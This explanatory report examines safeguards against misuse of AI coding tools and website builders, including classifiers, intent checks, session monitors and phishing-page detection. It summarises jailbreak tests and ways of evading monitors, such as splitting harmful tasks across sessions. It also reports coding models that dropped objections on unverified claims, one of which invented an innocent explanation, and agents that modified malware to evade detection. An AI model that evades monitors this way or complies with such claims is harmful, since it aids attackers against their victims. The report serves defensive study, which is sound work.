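In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the classifiers for Fable 5.1 flagged every harmful example in its coverage test. They also blocked far less defensive coding than Fable 5's classifiers had, and resisted an updated version of the automated adversary about as well. Classifiers can therefore raise fewer false alarms without weakening protection. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on another Anthropic system card, thezvi similarly noted that the share of tasks that set off the classifiers on one benchmark fell from 42% to 5%, with little change in robustness.

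The security company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and never got a complete working exploit from that model alone. In four sessions, its testers obtained one by combining material from Fable 5.1 that Anthropic's rules allow with work from a weaker model. No classifier on a single model can fully prevent this, because each request it receives may be acceptable. Anthropic expects weaker models could produce comparable results unaided, which would make Fable 5.1's contribution small.

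OpenAI uses a similar design for its three GPT-5.6 models, which it treats as highly capable in both cyber security and biology. According to NeuralTrust's summary of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a fast classifier first flags conversations about either topic, and a larger model trained to reason about safety then checks whether the reply breaks the rules. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

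According to the security vendor Penligent, the card states that UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cyber attacks in every round of testing before launch, and that these worked in long agent tasks. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the reported attacks before release, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute had also found a universal jailbreak for the previous model, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied.

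The tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards differed in length, access and tasks, so OpenAI's worse results may not mean its safeguards are weaker. UK AISI warned against comparing its Fable 5 results with its tests of other models. The results do suggest that skilled testers with a few days and good access usually make progress against any current system.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put more work into the model's own refusals, in addition to its existing classifiers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks, but gives no jailbreak success rates. Astra can also refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk.

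Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tested probes for detecting cyber misuse. It also found that probes and separate classifiers complement each other, so Anthropic's result is probably not specific to Claude. But both kinds of detector performed worse when the test material differed from the training material, which is a serious limitation for coding tools, where the same harmful content can take many forms. The study monitored only what users sent to the model and did not test whether a probe could flag an agent partway through a task.

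### Gaps in the evidence

Most of the strongest published results concern knowledge about weapons. The 4.4% and 0.05% figures and the single vulnerability in 198,000 attempts all come from tests of classifiers built to block it. Independent testing has had a similar focus. For example, OpenAI gave UK AISI unusually deep access to its safeguards, including unreleased prototypes and internal policy guidance, so it could test protections against biological misuse.

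Classifiers may detect weapons knowledge more easily than malicious code. A recipe for a nerve agent has few innocent uses, but a program that encrypts files could be ransomware or a backup tool. The tests on Fable 5 suggest that classifiers can still detect attack code well. The tests provide little evidence about fraud, most of which is outside those classifiers' scope.

It is also unclear how well classifiers work in long coding sessions. When Anthropic compared its probes and classifiers on recorded attacks, it cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, but an agent can read more than that from a project before it writes anything. The cyber tests run for hundreds of turns, but they measure whether the attacker completed a task or whether the safeguards raised a flag at some point. Their results don't show how often a classifier catches harmful text in one file among dozens, or a harmful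 program whose parts the agent wrote hours apart. Until someone publishes such a test, a company has to measure this in its own tool.

### Choices for a company that builds a coding tool

A company that builds on another firm's model should first find out which topics the firm's classifiers cover, whether they run on the interface the company uses, and whether they check files and commands as well as replies. If the classifiers cover weapons and malware but not fraud, the company can concentrate its own checks on fraud.

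Any classifier the company uses should receive the user's request, every file the model creates or changes, the commands the model runs and the information it sends to other software. After an edit, the classifier should also receive the whole file, because a three-line change may mean nothing by itself. Running a program can create files whose contents never appear in the model's own writing, so the tool has to scan those files separately.

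The best time to scan depends on the product. Code completion produces a few lines at a time and has to be fast, so a streaming check fits it best. An agent can wait a second or two before it saves a file or runs a command, which leaves time for a more careful check. A tool can also scan the finished project before the user downloads or publishes it. Because this scan covers the whole project, it can catch a program that looked harmless in pieces. But it comes too late if the user can already copy each file as the agent writes it, so an agent also needs an earlier check, and perhaps a session monitor to follow the work as a whole.

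Scanning every version of every file with a large classifier would take a lot of compute, because an agent may rewrite the same file many times. A cascade reduces this by having a small classifier scan every version and send only the suspicious ones to the large classifier. Suppose an agent saves 200 file versions during a job, and the small classifier uses a twentieth as much compute per scan as the large one and flags 5% of the versions. If each scan by the large classifier takes one unit of compute, the cascade takes 200 × 0.05 + 10 × 1 = 20 units, compared with 200 for running the large classifier on everything. The tool can save more compute by skipping files that have not changed since the last scan.

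Probes require access to the model's activations, which in practice only a company running the model itself has. Everyone else needs a separate classifier. Several are freely available, including Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard. They can check the user's input or the main model's output, and they label it with categories such as violent crime or sexual content. *SalamahBench* (2026), a study of safety in Arabic-language models, examined these three, but used them to grade answers rather than to block them in a live product. The classifiers' categories also suit conversation better than software, so a company should test them on its own files before relying on them.

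A coding tool's developer can also train a classifier as Anthropic did, starting from its own list of prohibited uses. The samples should include harmful content in each kind of file the tool produces, along with harmless files that look similar, such as a backup program to pair with ransomware. Ordinary malware scanners are also useful because they recognise known malicious code with little computation. However, they are unlikely to detect a newly written program, and they aren't designed to flag a dangerous recipe in a table.

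Before a new classifier blocks anything, the company can run it silently on real traffic, as Anthropic did for a month with its second-generation system. This shows how many requests it would have stopped, and staff can read a sample to estimate how many were harmful. With 50,000 harmless requests a day, a false-positive rate of 0.05% would wrongly block about 25, and a rate of 0.38% would block about 190. A small team could review 25 cases a day by hand, but probably not 190.

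When the classifier flags something, the company can block the request, hold the file for review, or hand the job to a weaker model. To stop an agent safely, the tool should also quarantine the flagged files, end any program the agent started from them, and keep a record for whoever reviews the case.

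## Checking intent, from a user's claims to the whole session

Code alone does not show what a user wants it for, so an intent check must also consider the user's claims, the surrounding project and the whole series of requests. The user's claims are the weakest evidence because lying is easy. The project is harder to fake, although the user controls much of it. The series of requests is the most reliable evidence because a user who wants a tool to write the parts of a harmful program has to ask for them. But the pattern may become clear only after the tool has written most of the parts.

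### What the user says

A claim of permission is informative only if honest users make it more often than attackers do:

odds of honesty after the claim = odds before × (share of honest users who make the claim ÷ share of attackers who make it)

Suppose again that 90 authorised testers and 10 attackers ask for the same network scanner, so the odds that a requester is honest are 9 to 1. If 80% of each group claims to have permission, the claim doesn't change those odds. But suppose the tool requires proof of control over the network, which 60% of the testers and 1% of the attackers can supply. The odds that someone who supplies proof is honest are then 540 to 1. However, the 36 testers without proof can't get the scanner that way.

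Real coding tools have often accepted the claim without proof. The best public evidence is *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 study by Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group. Talos collected prompt logs from attackers' computers that ran Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers had accidentally exposed the logs online. Some used the models to write malicious software and others to expand criminal operations. Many were looking for vulnerabilities, with or without permission.

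In many cases, the logs Talos reviewed show that a user simply claimed to own the equipment, or described the work as a security competition or a bug bounty (a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws), and the model required no proof. Talos found no sophisticated tricks in the logs.

In one case, a model first objected to a bulk-mail project because the recipients had never signed up to the service and the subject lines implied they had. The user then made one unverified claim about where the addresses came from, and the model dropped its objection. The dataset names contradicted the claim, but the model made up its own innocent explanation for them.

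Models were sometimes stricter, and several asked for a written scope or a link to a bounty programme before they would test a company's systems. But they were inconsistent, even with the same person. In some of one Portuguese-speaking user's 64 sessions, the model asked for written authorisation before running an exploit and declined to build a form for stealing passwords. In others, it started password attacks after only a brief claim of ownership.

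VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes a smaller set of logs, from an attacker's sessions that the security firm OpenAnalysis recovered. Codex refused several of the clearer requests, including one to scan a live target without authorisation.

The Talos study covers only attackers who left logs where researchers could find them, which is its main limit. It probably misses careful attackers and many people who gave up after a first refusal, since they would have left little behind. Talos describes cases but doesn't count users, requests or refusals, so readers can't calculate a success rate from its findings. Logs from a user's machine also don't show whether the provider later banned the account. The study is therefore strong evidence that unverified claims work on real coding tools, though it provides only weak evidence of how often they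 work.

A tool can still ask users what the code is for. As long as the tool doesn't treat the answer as permission, a reviewer can compare the stated purpose with the project and with later requests.

### What the surrounding project shows

Project files can support a user's claim. One workspace Talos examined was built around a private bug bounty. Its instructions listed the systems the user could test, the systems and kinds of flaw that were off limits, and the payment for each level of severity. The work produced more than 40 findings, each with evidence and a draft report. Talos thought the user was probably a legitimate researcher. The restrictions are a good reason to agree, because an attacker has little use for a list of targets to avoid.

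Contradictions within a session can be even more informative. Another user repeatedly described the work as a security competition, but the targets appeared to be live services, including surveillance-camera platforms. A third claimed to be testing the defences of a home network and later insisted that the connected devices were virtual machines, but Talos concluded that the user probably controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model objected repeatedly in that case, but it had already delivered a basic tool for flooding websites with traffic.

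A check at the start of that project would have found nothing, because the evidence appeared only once the tool was running. A coding agent should therefore repeat the check when the facts change, for example before it contacts a new outside system or deploys a program.

The user writes many of the project's files, though, and can put false claims in them. Talos found users who had saved a claim of permission in the agent's long-term memory, where it affected every later session. A statement in a file or in memory deserves no more trust than the same statement in chat.

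Facts that the user can't easily change are better evidence than the user's claims. If someone claims to be working on a bug bounty, the tool can look up the company's list of systems in scope. If someone claims to own a website, the tool can ask them to publish a code on it, which only the owner could do. Providers use similar evidence when they grant verified access.

A genuine role in security work doesn't prove good intent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the attacker had also broken into and extorted. A check of that person's record as a researcher might have found real payments. Permission to do a particular task on a particular system is therefore better evidence than a general reputation.

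Many harmless projects contain no useful evidence. A student's new folder, for example, has no scope document and no history. A tool that treats missing evidence as suspicious will mostly inconvenience beginners and people with small projects.

### What the series of requests adds up to

Suppose a customer of the bakery asks its assistant for the flour mix on Monday, the resting time on Tuesday and the oven temperature on Wednesday. Each answer might be harmless by itself, but together they give away much of the recipe for the house bread. If the assistant starts each conversation afresh, only the customer ever has all three answers together.

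Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much this helps an attacker. They tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, through the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. They gave each model two harmful goals, a phishing kit and an incendiary weapon, each divided into parts. An attempt counted as successful if the results covered at least half of what the goal required.

| How the model received the parts | Average attack success rate |
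|---|---|
| All in one request | 18.7% |
| One at a time in the same conversation | 26.0% |
| Each in a separate session | 37.4% |

Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures as the work was spread out more, which suggests that the purpose became harder to detect. But splitting the work made no meaningful difference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The averages also cover only two goals, so they are a poor guide to other kinds of harm.

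Talos found the same approach in real attacks. Some users divided risky work among several sessions and files. The operators of one attack toolkit spread it over more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective. Talos found little or no sign that the models objected, and the operators broke into several systems, mainly in Southeast Asia. A monitor that followed only one of those agents would also have lacked the full objective, so monitors need to group the agents that work for one user.

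Judging replies one at a time can also make a conversation look safer than it is. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found this in covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. The tests used chat rather than coding tools and concerned physical attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, reports that all four produced feasible information for an attack, each in under 12 hours. Two helped with an explosive device and two with attacks on the electrical grid. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

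The investigators' prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals, removal of information and account suspension, but the investigators got around these with common techniques. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that they used ordinary subscriber accounts and posed as people with limited knowledge of AI. Their prepared prompts failed on all four platforms, and the investigators succeeded only when they adapted their follow-up questions to the answers. A fixed test using the prepared prompts would therefore have given all four platforms a perfect score.

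OpenAI later reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that only three fell short of its current policy, but GAO still got what it wanted from the conversations. One company suspended the investigators' account, but only after the test had ended.

GAO ran one test on each platform and did not publish which company produced which result, so readers can't rank the products or estimate a success rate from its report. All four companies said they had since improved their products. The tests are evidence that a refusal doesn't always stop a persistent user, but they don't show how a coding tool would have responded to the same person.

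GAO's Kevin Walsh concluded that working out the motive behind a question "is currently beyond this technology", according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). That is reasonable for single questions, but a monitor can avoid part of the problem by tracking what a user has obtained separately from what the user says it is for, as Isak and Dressman recommend. A user can rephrase a request to hide its purpose, but the finished parts still have to work together.

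### How a session monitor works

A session monitor keeps a record of the user's requests and the agent's files, commands and results. At set points, it reads the record or a summary of it and scores how likely the work as a whole is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold, the monitor sends the case to a stronger model or a person for review. If that reviewer judges the work harmful, the provider can stop the session and restrict the account.

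Summaries keep the cost down. If a monitor rereads the whole history after every message, it reads the first message again each time. For n messages of L tokens each, the total is

tokens read = L × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2

A session with 200 messages of 500 tokens contains 100,000 tokens, but this monitor would read about 10 million. If it instead read each new message with a 2,000-token summary of the earlier ones, it would read 200 × 2,500 = 500,000 tokens, a twentieth as many. Reusing earlier computation or running the monitor only before important steps, such as publishing a site or contacting an outside system, can also reduce the computation needed for rereading.

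The summary may leave out the part that matters. A login page looks unimportant until the user asks, perhaps weeks later, for something that turns it into a phishing page. Isak and Dressman found that a detector built on compressed histories became less accurate when harmless or repeated sessions filled the record. A safer design keeps the original record for a limited time, so a reviewer can reread it when a later request changes its meaning.

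*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested how well monitors catch harmful tasks split across several requests. The benchmark includes 582 harmful tasks for agents, each divided into three to thirteen requests, and a second version of each with harmless requests mixed in. After reading part of a session, a monitor gave it a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The researchers set the threshold for flagging a session so that at most 10% of harmless sessions were flagged.

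They also checked whether the first flag came at a useful time. They defined a "harm window" that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one example, the window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending a deceptive email, and closes at message 68, when it completes the theft, so a flag at message 71 would be too late. The table gives the results for four monitors that used the open model Gemma 4.

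| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Harmful sessions flagged at any time | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole history | The purpose of all the tasks together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole history | The agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Passages that a first model picks from the history | The agent's action, using those passages | 93.2% | 49.5% |

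Reading the history raised the detection rate from 78% to about 95%. But even the best monitor raised its first flag inside the window in only half of the harmful sessions. The timing figures are also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the best threshold after seeing the results. When they fixed it in advance, the figures for Gemma fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. They often concerned preparatory steps, and one of the 21 that the researchers examined came before anything harmful had appeared. An early flag that stops the session interrupts work that may be innocent, but one that only sends the case to a stronger model is helpful, because the second check can begin before the agent does any damage.

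What a monitor judges also matters for detecting prompt injection. The monitor that looked for a harmful purpose in all the tasks together did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.52. The one that read the same history but judged the agent's current action scored 0.985. A coding agent faces both prompt injection and harmful requests, so judging its actions is usually the better choice.

These results probably overstate how well monitors would work against a determined user. A monitor that read only the current message caught 78% of the harmful sessions, so in most of them at least one step looked suspicious by itself. A skilled attacker would try to avoid such steps, and the recorded sessions could not adapt to the monitor. A single Gemma model also wrote the agent's messages and simulated the results of its tools. Pramod and colleagues say that doing well on the benchmark does not show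 that a monitor is robust to an intentional attacker.

### From a flag to a restricted account

Because misuse is rare, most flags fall on harmless work, as with output classifiers, and a 10% false-positive rate makes this much worse. If 100 of a tool's 100,000 sessions are harmful, a monitor with that rate that detects 95% of the harmful sessions would flag 95 harmful sessions and 9,990 harmless ones.

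A second check by a stronger model, like the larger classifier in a cascade, can make the list of flagged sessions short enough for people to review. If the stronger model keeps 90% of the correctly flagged sessions and clears 99% of the others, about 86 harmful and 100 harmless sessions remain. The real figures may be worse, because the two models may make the same mistakes.

While the case waits for review, the tool has to either pause the agent or let it continue. Pausing every flagged session would interrupt one in ten honest users in this example. A better option is to let harmless steps, such as editing text, continue and hold steps that would be hard to undo, such as running a program against an outside system. A person can then decide whether to allow the held steps before any damage occurs. The tool also has to hold any text that would be harmful as soon as the user reads it.

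Sessions in which the model refuses need different treatment. Pramod and colleagues cut harmful sessions off where the agent first committed to harm and had it refuse instead. With most of the models they tried, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these sessions. They count these flags as errors because the agent did nothing harmful. That makes sense if a flag would interrupt the session, since the refusal has already prevented the harm.

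A refused request can still be useful evidence for account enforcement. A person who asks for ransomware, is refused, and asks for its parts the next day reveals more about their purpose than someone who asks only for the parts. GAO's investigators also continued after refusals. A monitor could therefore ignore an isolated refusal when deciding whether to stop a session, but include repeated refusals in the account's history. It should give them little weight, because models also refuse legitimate security work.

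The restriction should match the strength of the evidence. An uncertain case may justify moving the user to a weaker model or asking for proof of permission. Suspending an account is much more serious, especially for someone whose job depends on the tool, so a person should normally read the original record first. The user also needs a way to appeal, since the reviewer may not know about a contract or client that would explain the work.

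### Adding up what a user has obtained

A monitor that resets after every session will miss work that a user spreads over several days. Isak and Dressman designed Magnet to keep a running inventory for each user. Experts first list the components needed for each kind of attack. Magnet then records which of those components each session produced and keeps them in the user's inventory. The table shows how this would work for the bakery's recipe.

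| Session | Flour mix | Water | Yeast | Resting time | Oven temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Inventory | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

By Wednesday, the customer has three of the five components, or 60%. If the threshold is 60%, the system flags the account. A second request for the flour mix doesn't change the total, and neither do harmless sessions in between, however many there are. A reviewer can also see which components led to the flag, which a single suspicion score would not show.

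The same permanence is a problem for honest users. A web developer who builds login pages and newsletter software for clients may eventually produce most of the components of a phishing kit. Suppose a kit has five components, and each month an honest developer has a 10% chance of producing any given one. After a month, the developer has produced an average of 0.5 components. After a year, the average is 5 × (1 − 0.9¹²) ≈ 3.6, which is above a 60% threshold of three components.

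Old entries could expire, but an attacker could wait for that to happen. A better solution may be to check whether the components fit together, for example whether the login page and the emails imitate the same bank. That requires storing more than a list of ones and zeros. Magnet also can't be expected to find an entirely new kind of attack, because the attack has to be on the experts' list.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes searching a user's history instead. When a new request arrives, the system retrieves earlier ones that could serve the same hidden goal, even if they are worded very differently, and a classifier judges them together. This avoids reading the whole history each time, but earlier requests that the search misses never reach the classifier. The paper presents the method as a way to choose cases for closer examination, not as a complete defence.

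### What developers have caught, and how late

Developers' own reports are the main evidence on how account monitoring works in practice. In September 2025, attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues attack methods, describes them as a spy group with a likely link to China. The attackers split the attack into separate tasks and took on false roles to make the work seem legitimate.

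Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published that November, describes an operation that AI ran largely by itself under human supervision. Anthropic banned the accounts and added ways to flag similar attacks, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). Monitoring ended the campaign on Claude and may have limited the damage, but some of the break-ins had already succeeded.

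Anthropic's 2026 report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used Claude to automate much of its work, from phishing to stealing data. When security software detected the group's malware, its AI agents modified the malware until it evaded detection. The human operators mainly adjusted the instructions that Claude Code followed.

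Anthropic found that the group had targeted more than 20 organisations. By the time Anthropic stopped the activity, the group had taken email records from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority. The report is therefore good evidence that monitoring can find even a sophisticated group, but not that it does so before the group causes serious harm.

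Another case exposed a weakness in account-level enforcement. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole companies' keys for accessing AI models and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check would have found a genuine company, because the account belonged to a victim of the theft.

Sudden changes in the kind of work, the time of day or the location could be signs of a stolen key. The provider should then revoke the key and contact the company rather than suspend the whole account, which would interrupt the victim's legitimate work. The company's product may still stop working until the company replaces the key, so a coding tool's maker should plan for this.

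The attacks leave little time for review. In one break-in, the criminals went from first access to large-scale theft within hours. In another, they went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. If a monitor flags such a session in the evening and nobody reviews it until morning, the provider can ban the account but can't undo the theft. That is a strong reason to hold the riskiest steps automatically.

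There are also enough cases to require automation. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched a year of misuse on Anthropic's models to MITRE's catalogue. A summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), reports that Anthropic banned 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% of them, or 560 accounts, had used AI to build tools for attacks, such as malware, which made writing code the most common use among the people Anthropic caught.

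Guru and colleagues question whether an attacker's technical skill or range of methods is a good measure of the danger. The Talos cases support their doubt, since a user who understood little about programming still obtained a working attack tool. A monitor should therefore judge what the finished work can do, and should not treat basic questions or clumsy wording as signs of innocence.

Anthropic says it strengthened its safeguards after each case in its 2026 report. Google uses what it learns from misuse of Gemini to improve its classifiers and the model itself. These changes make known attacks harder to repeat, but outsiders can't calculate how much harder from the companies' descriptions.

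New methods also keep appearing, and a monitor trained only on past cases could miss them. Larsen (2026), in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, reports that Google's threat researchers had for the first time found a criminal exploiting a previously unknown flaw with code that they believe AI helped develop.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models and points to their stronger safeguards. Those safeguards may be part of the reason, but Fable 5 became public only in June 2026, so attackers had much less time to misuse it than Anthropic's older models.

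None of these reports gives a detection rate, because developers can describe only the misuse they found. They also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic notes that its examples are not typical. The Talos logs have a different bias, since they come from attackers who were careless with their own files. Both kinds of evidence indicate that attackers get real help from coding tools, but neither shows what share of these attackers the developers catch. A company could estimate this for its own monitor by running planted test sessions through it and counting how many it flags.

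### Privacy and the limits of one provider's view

A monitor that follows users for months collects a detailed record of their work. For a coding tool, this may include unreleased products, passwords left in files and clients' data. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a form of surveillance and warn that high accuracy on a benchmark doesn't make it ready to control real traffic. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* raises questions about consent, how long to keep the histories, who may read them and how to audit that access.

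A provider that deletes records after 30 days can never see all of a project that an attacker spreads over three months. But if it keeps records for a year, a thief or a curious employee could read a year of everyone's code, although almost all of those users have done nothing wrong. The provider can reduce this risk by keeping ordinary sessions briefly and preserving only those its monitor has flagged, but the deleted sessions may contain the missing parts of an attacker's project.

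Another compromise is for the provider to delete the code and keep only a list of its components, like Magnet's inventory. This protects the user's work much better than storing full transcripts, but a reviewer could no longer check whether the list was right, and the user would have trouble disputing it. Suspending someone based on the list alone would be unfair, so the provider would have to watch the next session more closely or ask the user for an explanation.

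A company should tell users what records it keeps, let only a few trained reviewers read them, and log each time they do. It also has to decide what a customer's own administrators may see. A manager who can search a team's flagged sessions may use them to judge employees' work rather than to prevent misuse.

Even with more data, Magnet could miss attackers who divide their work among several accounts, because it groups sessions by user account. Isak and Dressman assumed that attackers would not do this, but real attackers can. A provider may be able to link accounts through payment details, network addresses or similar code, but many innocent people share an office network or start from the same public template. Linking accounts too readily could therefore attach one suspicious user's history to everyone in a company or classroom.

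No provider sees what someone does with another provider's model. Talos found one user who spent a long time trying to persuade a model that kept refusing, then moved to an uncensored model that carried out the work quickly. To the first provider, this would have looked like a success because the harmful requests stopped. If the second model runs on the user's own computer, no company receives the requests.

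Providers can warn each other about attackers, and Anthropic shares information about its cases with authorities and industry partners where it considers this appropriate. These warnings help most after someone has identified a campaign, and are less useful for finding one whose separate parts look harmless to every provider. Sharing all users' histories to find such campaigns would create a far greater privacy risk than sharing warnings.

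A company that builds a coding tool on several providers' models is better placed than the providers to check a user's intent. The company can see the whole project, including which model wrote each file, while each provider receives only the requests that the tool sends to its model. If the company relies on the providers to monitor its users, nobody may be checking how the files fit together.

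## Website builders and fraudulent pages

A website builder company can check its users' work more thoroughly than most makers of coding tools can, because it often writes, hosts and publishes the page. It can read the finished code before anyone visits and take the page offline later. A fraudulent login or payment page can use the same code as an honest one, so the company has to check whom the page claims to represent and where it sends what visitors type.

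Phishers were using free web hosting before AI could write the pages. In its *Phishing Landscape Studies*, Interisle counted more than 450,000 phishing attacks in the year to April 2024 at subdomain providers, which let users publish under the provider's own web address. These made up 24% of all the attacks it recorded. Strutt and Piscitello (2026) found in *Phishing Landscape 2026* that phishing on free hosting accounts fell the following year and then grew again. They mention v0, an AI website builder from the hosting company Vercel, as one attraction for phishers.

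### The public evidence

Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell phishing protection and benefit when the threat looks large. The builders' own figures are a useful check, since a builder has little reason to exaggerate misuse of its product, though it may overstate how well it responds.

Guardio Labs' *VibeScamming* (2025) compared ChatGPT, Claude and the website builder Lovable. Guardio sells software that blocks scam sites. Its researchers played a beginner who wanted to steal Microsoft passwords, and gave each tool the same scripted requests, with follow-ups that depended on whether the tool had refused. They awarded up to 380 points for useful help and converted the total to a scale on which 10 means highly resistant to misuse:

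resistance = 10 × (1 − points ÷ 380)

According to iHLS's *New Research Highlights Vulnerabilities of Popular AI Tools in Phishing Scams*, ChatGPT was the most resistant of the three tools, followed by Claude with a score of 4.3 (about 217 points) and Lovable with 1.8 (about 312 points). In the opening stage, Lovable complied immediately and earned all 50 points, while ChatGPT and Claude refused at first but then gave enough help to earn 25.

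In its chat reply, Lovable declined to help with other parts of the scam, but it had already built the page and put it online.

The scores reflect both willingness to help and ability to do so. For help with hosting, Lovable earned 19 of 20 points, compared with 11 for Claude and 4 for ChatGPT, largely because it publishes every page automatically. The test also covered only one scenario, and all three products have changed since April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the current versions.

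Evidence from real attacks followed in August 2025. *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing*, published by Proofpoint, which sells email security, reports that the company had detected tens of thousands of malicious Lovable web addresses in emails every month since February. One group can use hundreds of addresses, so this is not a count of separate frauds. One campaign sent hundreds of thousands of messages and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Another imitated the delivery company UPS and collected card details, using a page from a public Lovable project that any user could copy and change.

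Lovable told Proofpoint that it had removed a group of hundreds of phishing domains within the week. It had also introduced two checks in July: one runs while users write their requests, and the other scans published projects daily. Andriushchenko (2025), in *Lovable is where vibe coding meets security*, added that the automated system blocked about 1,000 projects a day and that staff had taken down over 300 sites in two weeks. At those rates, the system blocked about 47 projects for every site staff removed. The figures cover all policy violations, not just phishing, and Lovable did not publish how many of the blocked projects were harmless.

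*Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites* (De la Hoz, 2025) reports that attackers also used Vercel's v0 to copy the sign-in pages of several brands, including a customer of the login-software company Okta. Okta had no evidence that the attackers had obtained any passwords, according to *Hackers abuse generative AI tool to create phishing sites in 30 seconds* (Axios, 2025). Vercel restricted access to the pages, and its security chief, Ty Sbano, called misuse an industry-wide challenge.

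In a report under the EU's Digital Services Act, Vercel listed 8,460 phishing cases in which it took action. It found 3,851 of these itself, and outsiders reported the other 4,609. The report covers everything Vercel hosts and does not count pages made with v0 separately.

*Steal Smarter, Not Harder* (DeHarty, 2026), written for the phishing-protection company Cofense, showed that v0 would still produce a realistic Microsoft sign-in page. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (Malloy and Tegawende, 2026) found that only two of 40 models refused to copy a real website when the request came with a false but respectable purpose. *Corporate phishing technique uses popular AI web development platform* (Davison, 2026) reports that attackers have also misused other companies' services. The security company Kaspersky found them using Tencent's EdgeOne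 Pages and, earlier, the app builder Bubble.

All this is strong evidence that criminals use website builders, but it does not show what share of any builder's pages are fraudulent or how much the newer checks have helped.

### Checking the request

The first check runs before the builder writes anything, and it can stop a user who openly asks for a page to steal passwords. It should also cover uploaded screenshots and any existing project the user copies, because a short request that seems innocent may refer to an image of a bank's website.

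Checking the request for a brand name misses users who ask for a plain login page and add a bank's name later. It can also block honest designers, who regularly build login pages and often name the client. When a request names a brand, examining the finished page more closely is therefore better than refusing.

### Checking the finished page

A website builder should mainly check whether a finished page both imitates a brand and collects passwords, card numbers or other secrets. Honest sites often do one or the other. A news article may show a bank's logo, and almost every online shop asks for card details. When a page does both, the builder needs to find out whether the publisher has any connection with the brand.

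The check should examine the page as it appears in a browser, because scripts can add text and forms after it loads. It should also trace where the form sends its data, which a screenshot cannot show. The builder has an advantage over outside scanners because it has the project's source code and often runs the database behind the page.

Logo matching is not enough to identify a brand. Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *PhishGen* that a logo-based detector flagged 15.5% of AI-made phishing pages, compared with 53.1% of pages from real phishing kits, because the AI-made pages usually reproduced the brand's name without its logo. A website builder should therefore also compare a page's text, layout and web address with those of real brands.

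Some fraudulent pages use an invented brand instead of imitating a known one. *A $25 template helped scammers build hundreds of phantom bank domains* (Markovic, 2026) describes websites for banks that do not exist, which scammers used to support romance fraud and other schemes. Checking these sites against a list of real banks would find no match. The website builder could instead ask anyone publishing a bank's website for the bank's licence number and look it up in the regulator's register.

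Other fraudulent pages have no password form. Markovic (2026), in *Scammers use genuine Google sign-ins to sell costly, unverified AI subscriptions*, reports on more than 100 fake subscription sites that used Google's real sign-in screen and charged up to $2,000 a year. In other cases, the builder hosts only the first page, which sends visitors to a fraud elsewhere. The security company Trend Micro found 52 fake CAPTCHA pages on Vercel's shared domain and 43 on Lovable's. These pages imitate the tests that websites use to block automated visitors. The builder has to follow the links on such pages as well as read the pages themselves.

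A crude version of the check can easily flag legitimate pages. Many sites show Google's logo on a sign-in button beside their own password box, and shops display the logos of the cards they accept. Designers also rebuild famous login pages for practice or for a portfolio. The check should distinguish a page that offers a brand's service from one that impersonates the brand. For a portfolio piece, the builder can disable the form and label the page as a demonstration.

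### Checking at publication and after edits

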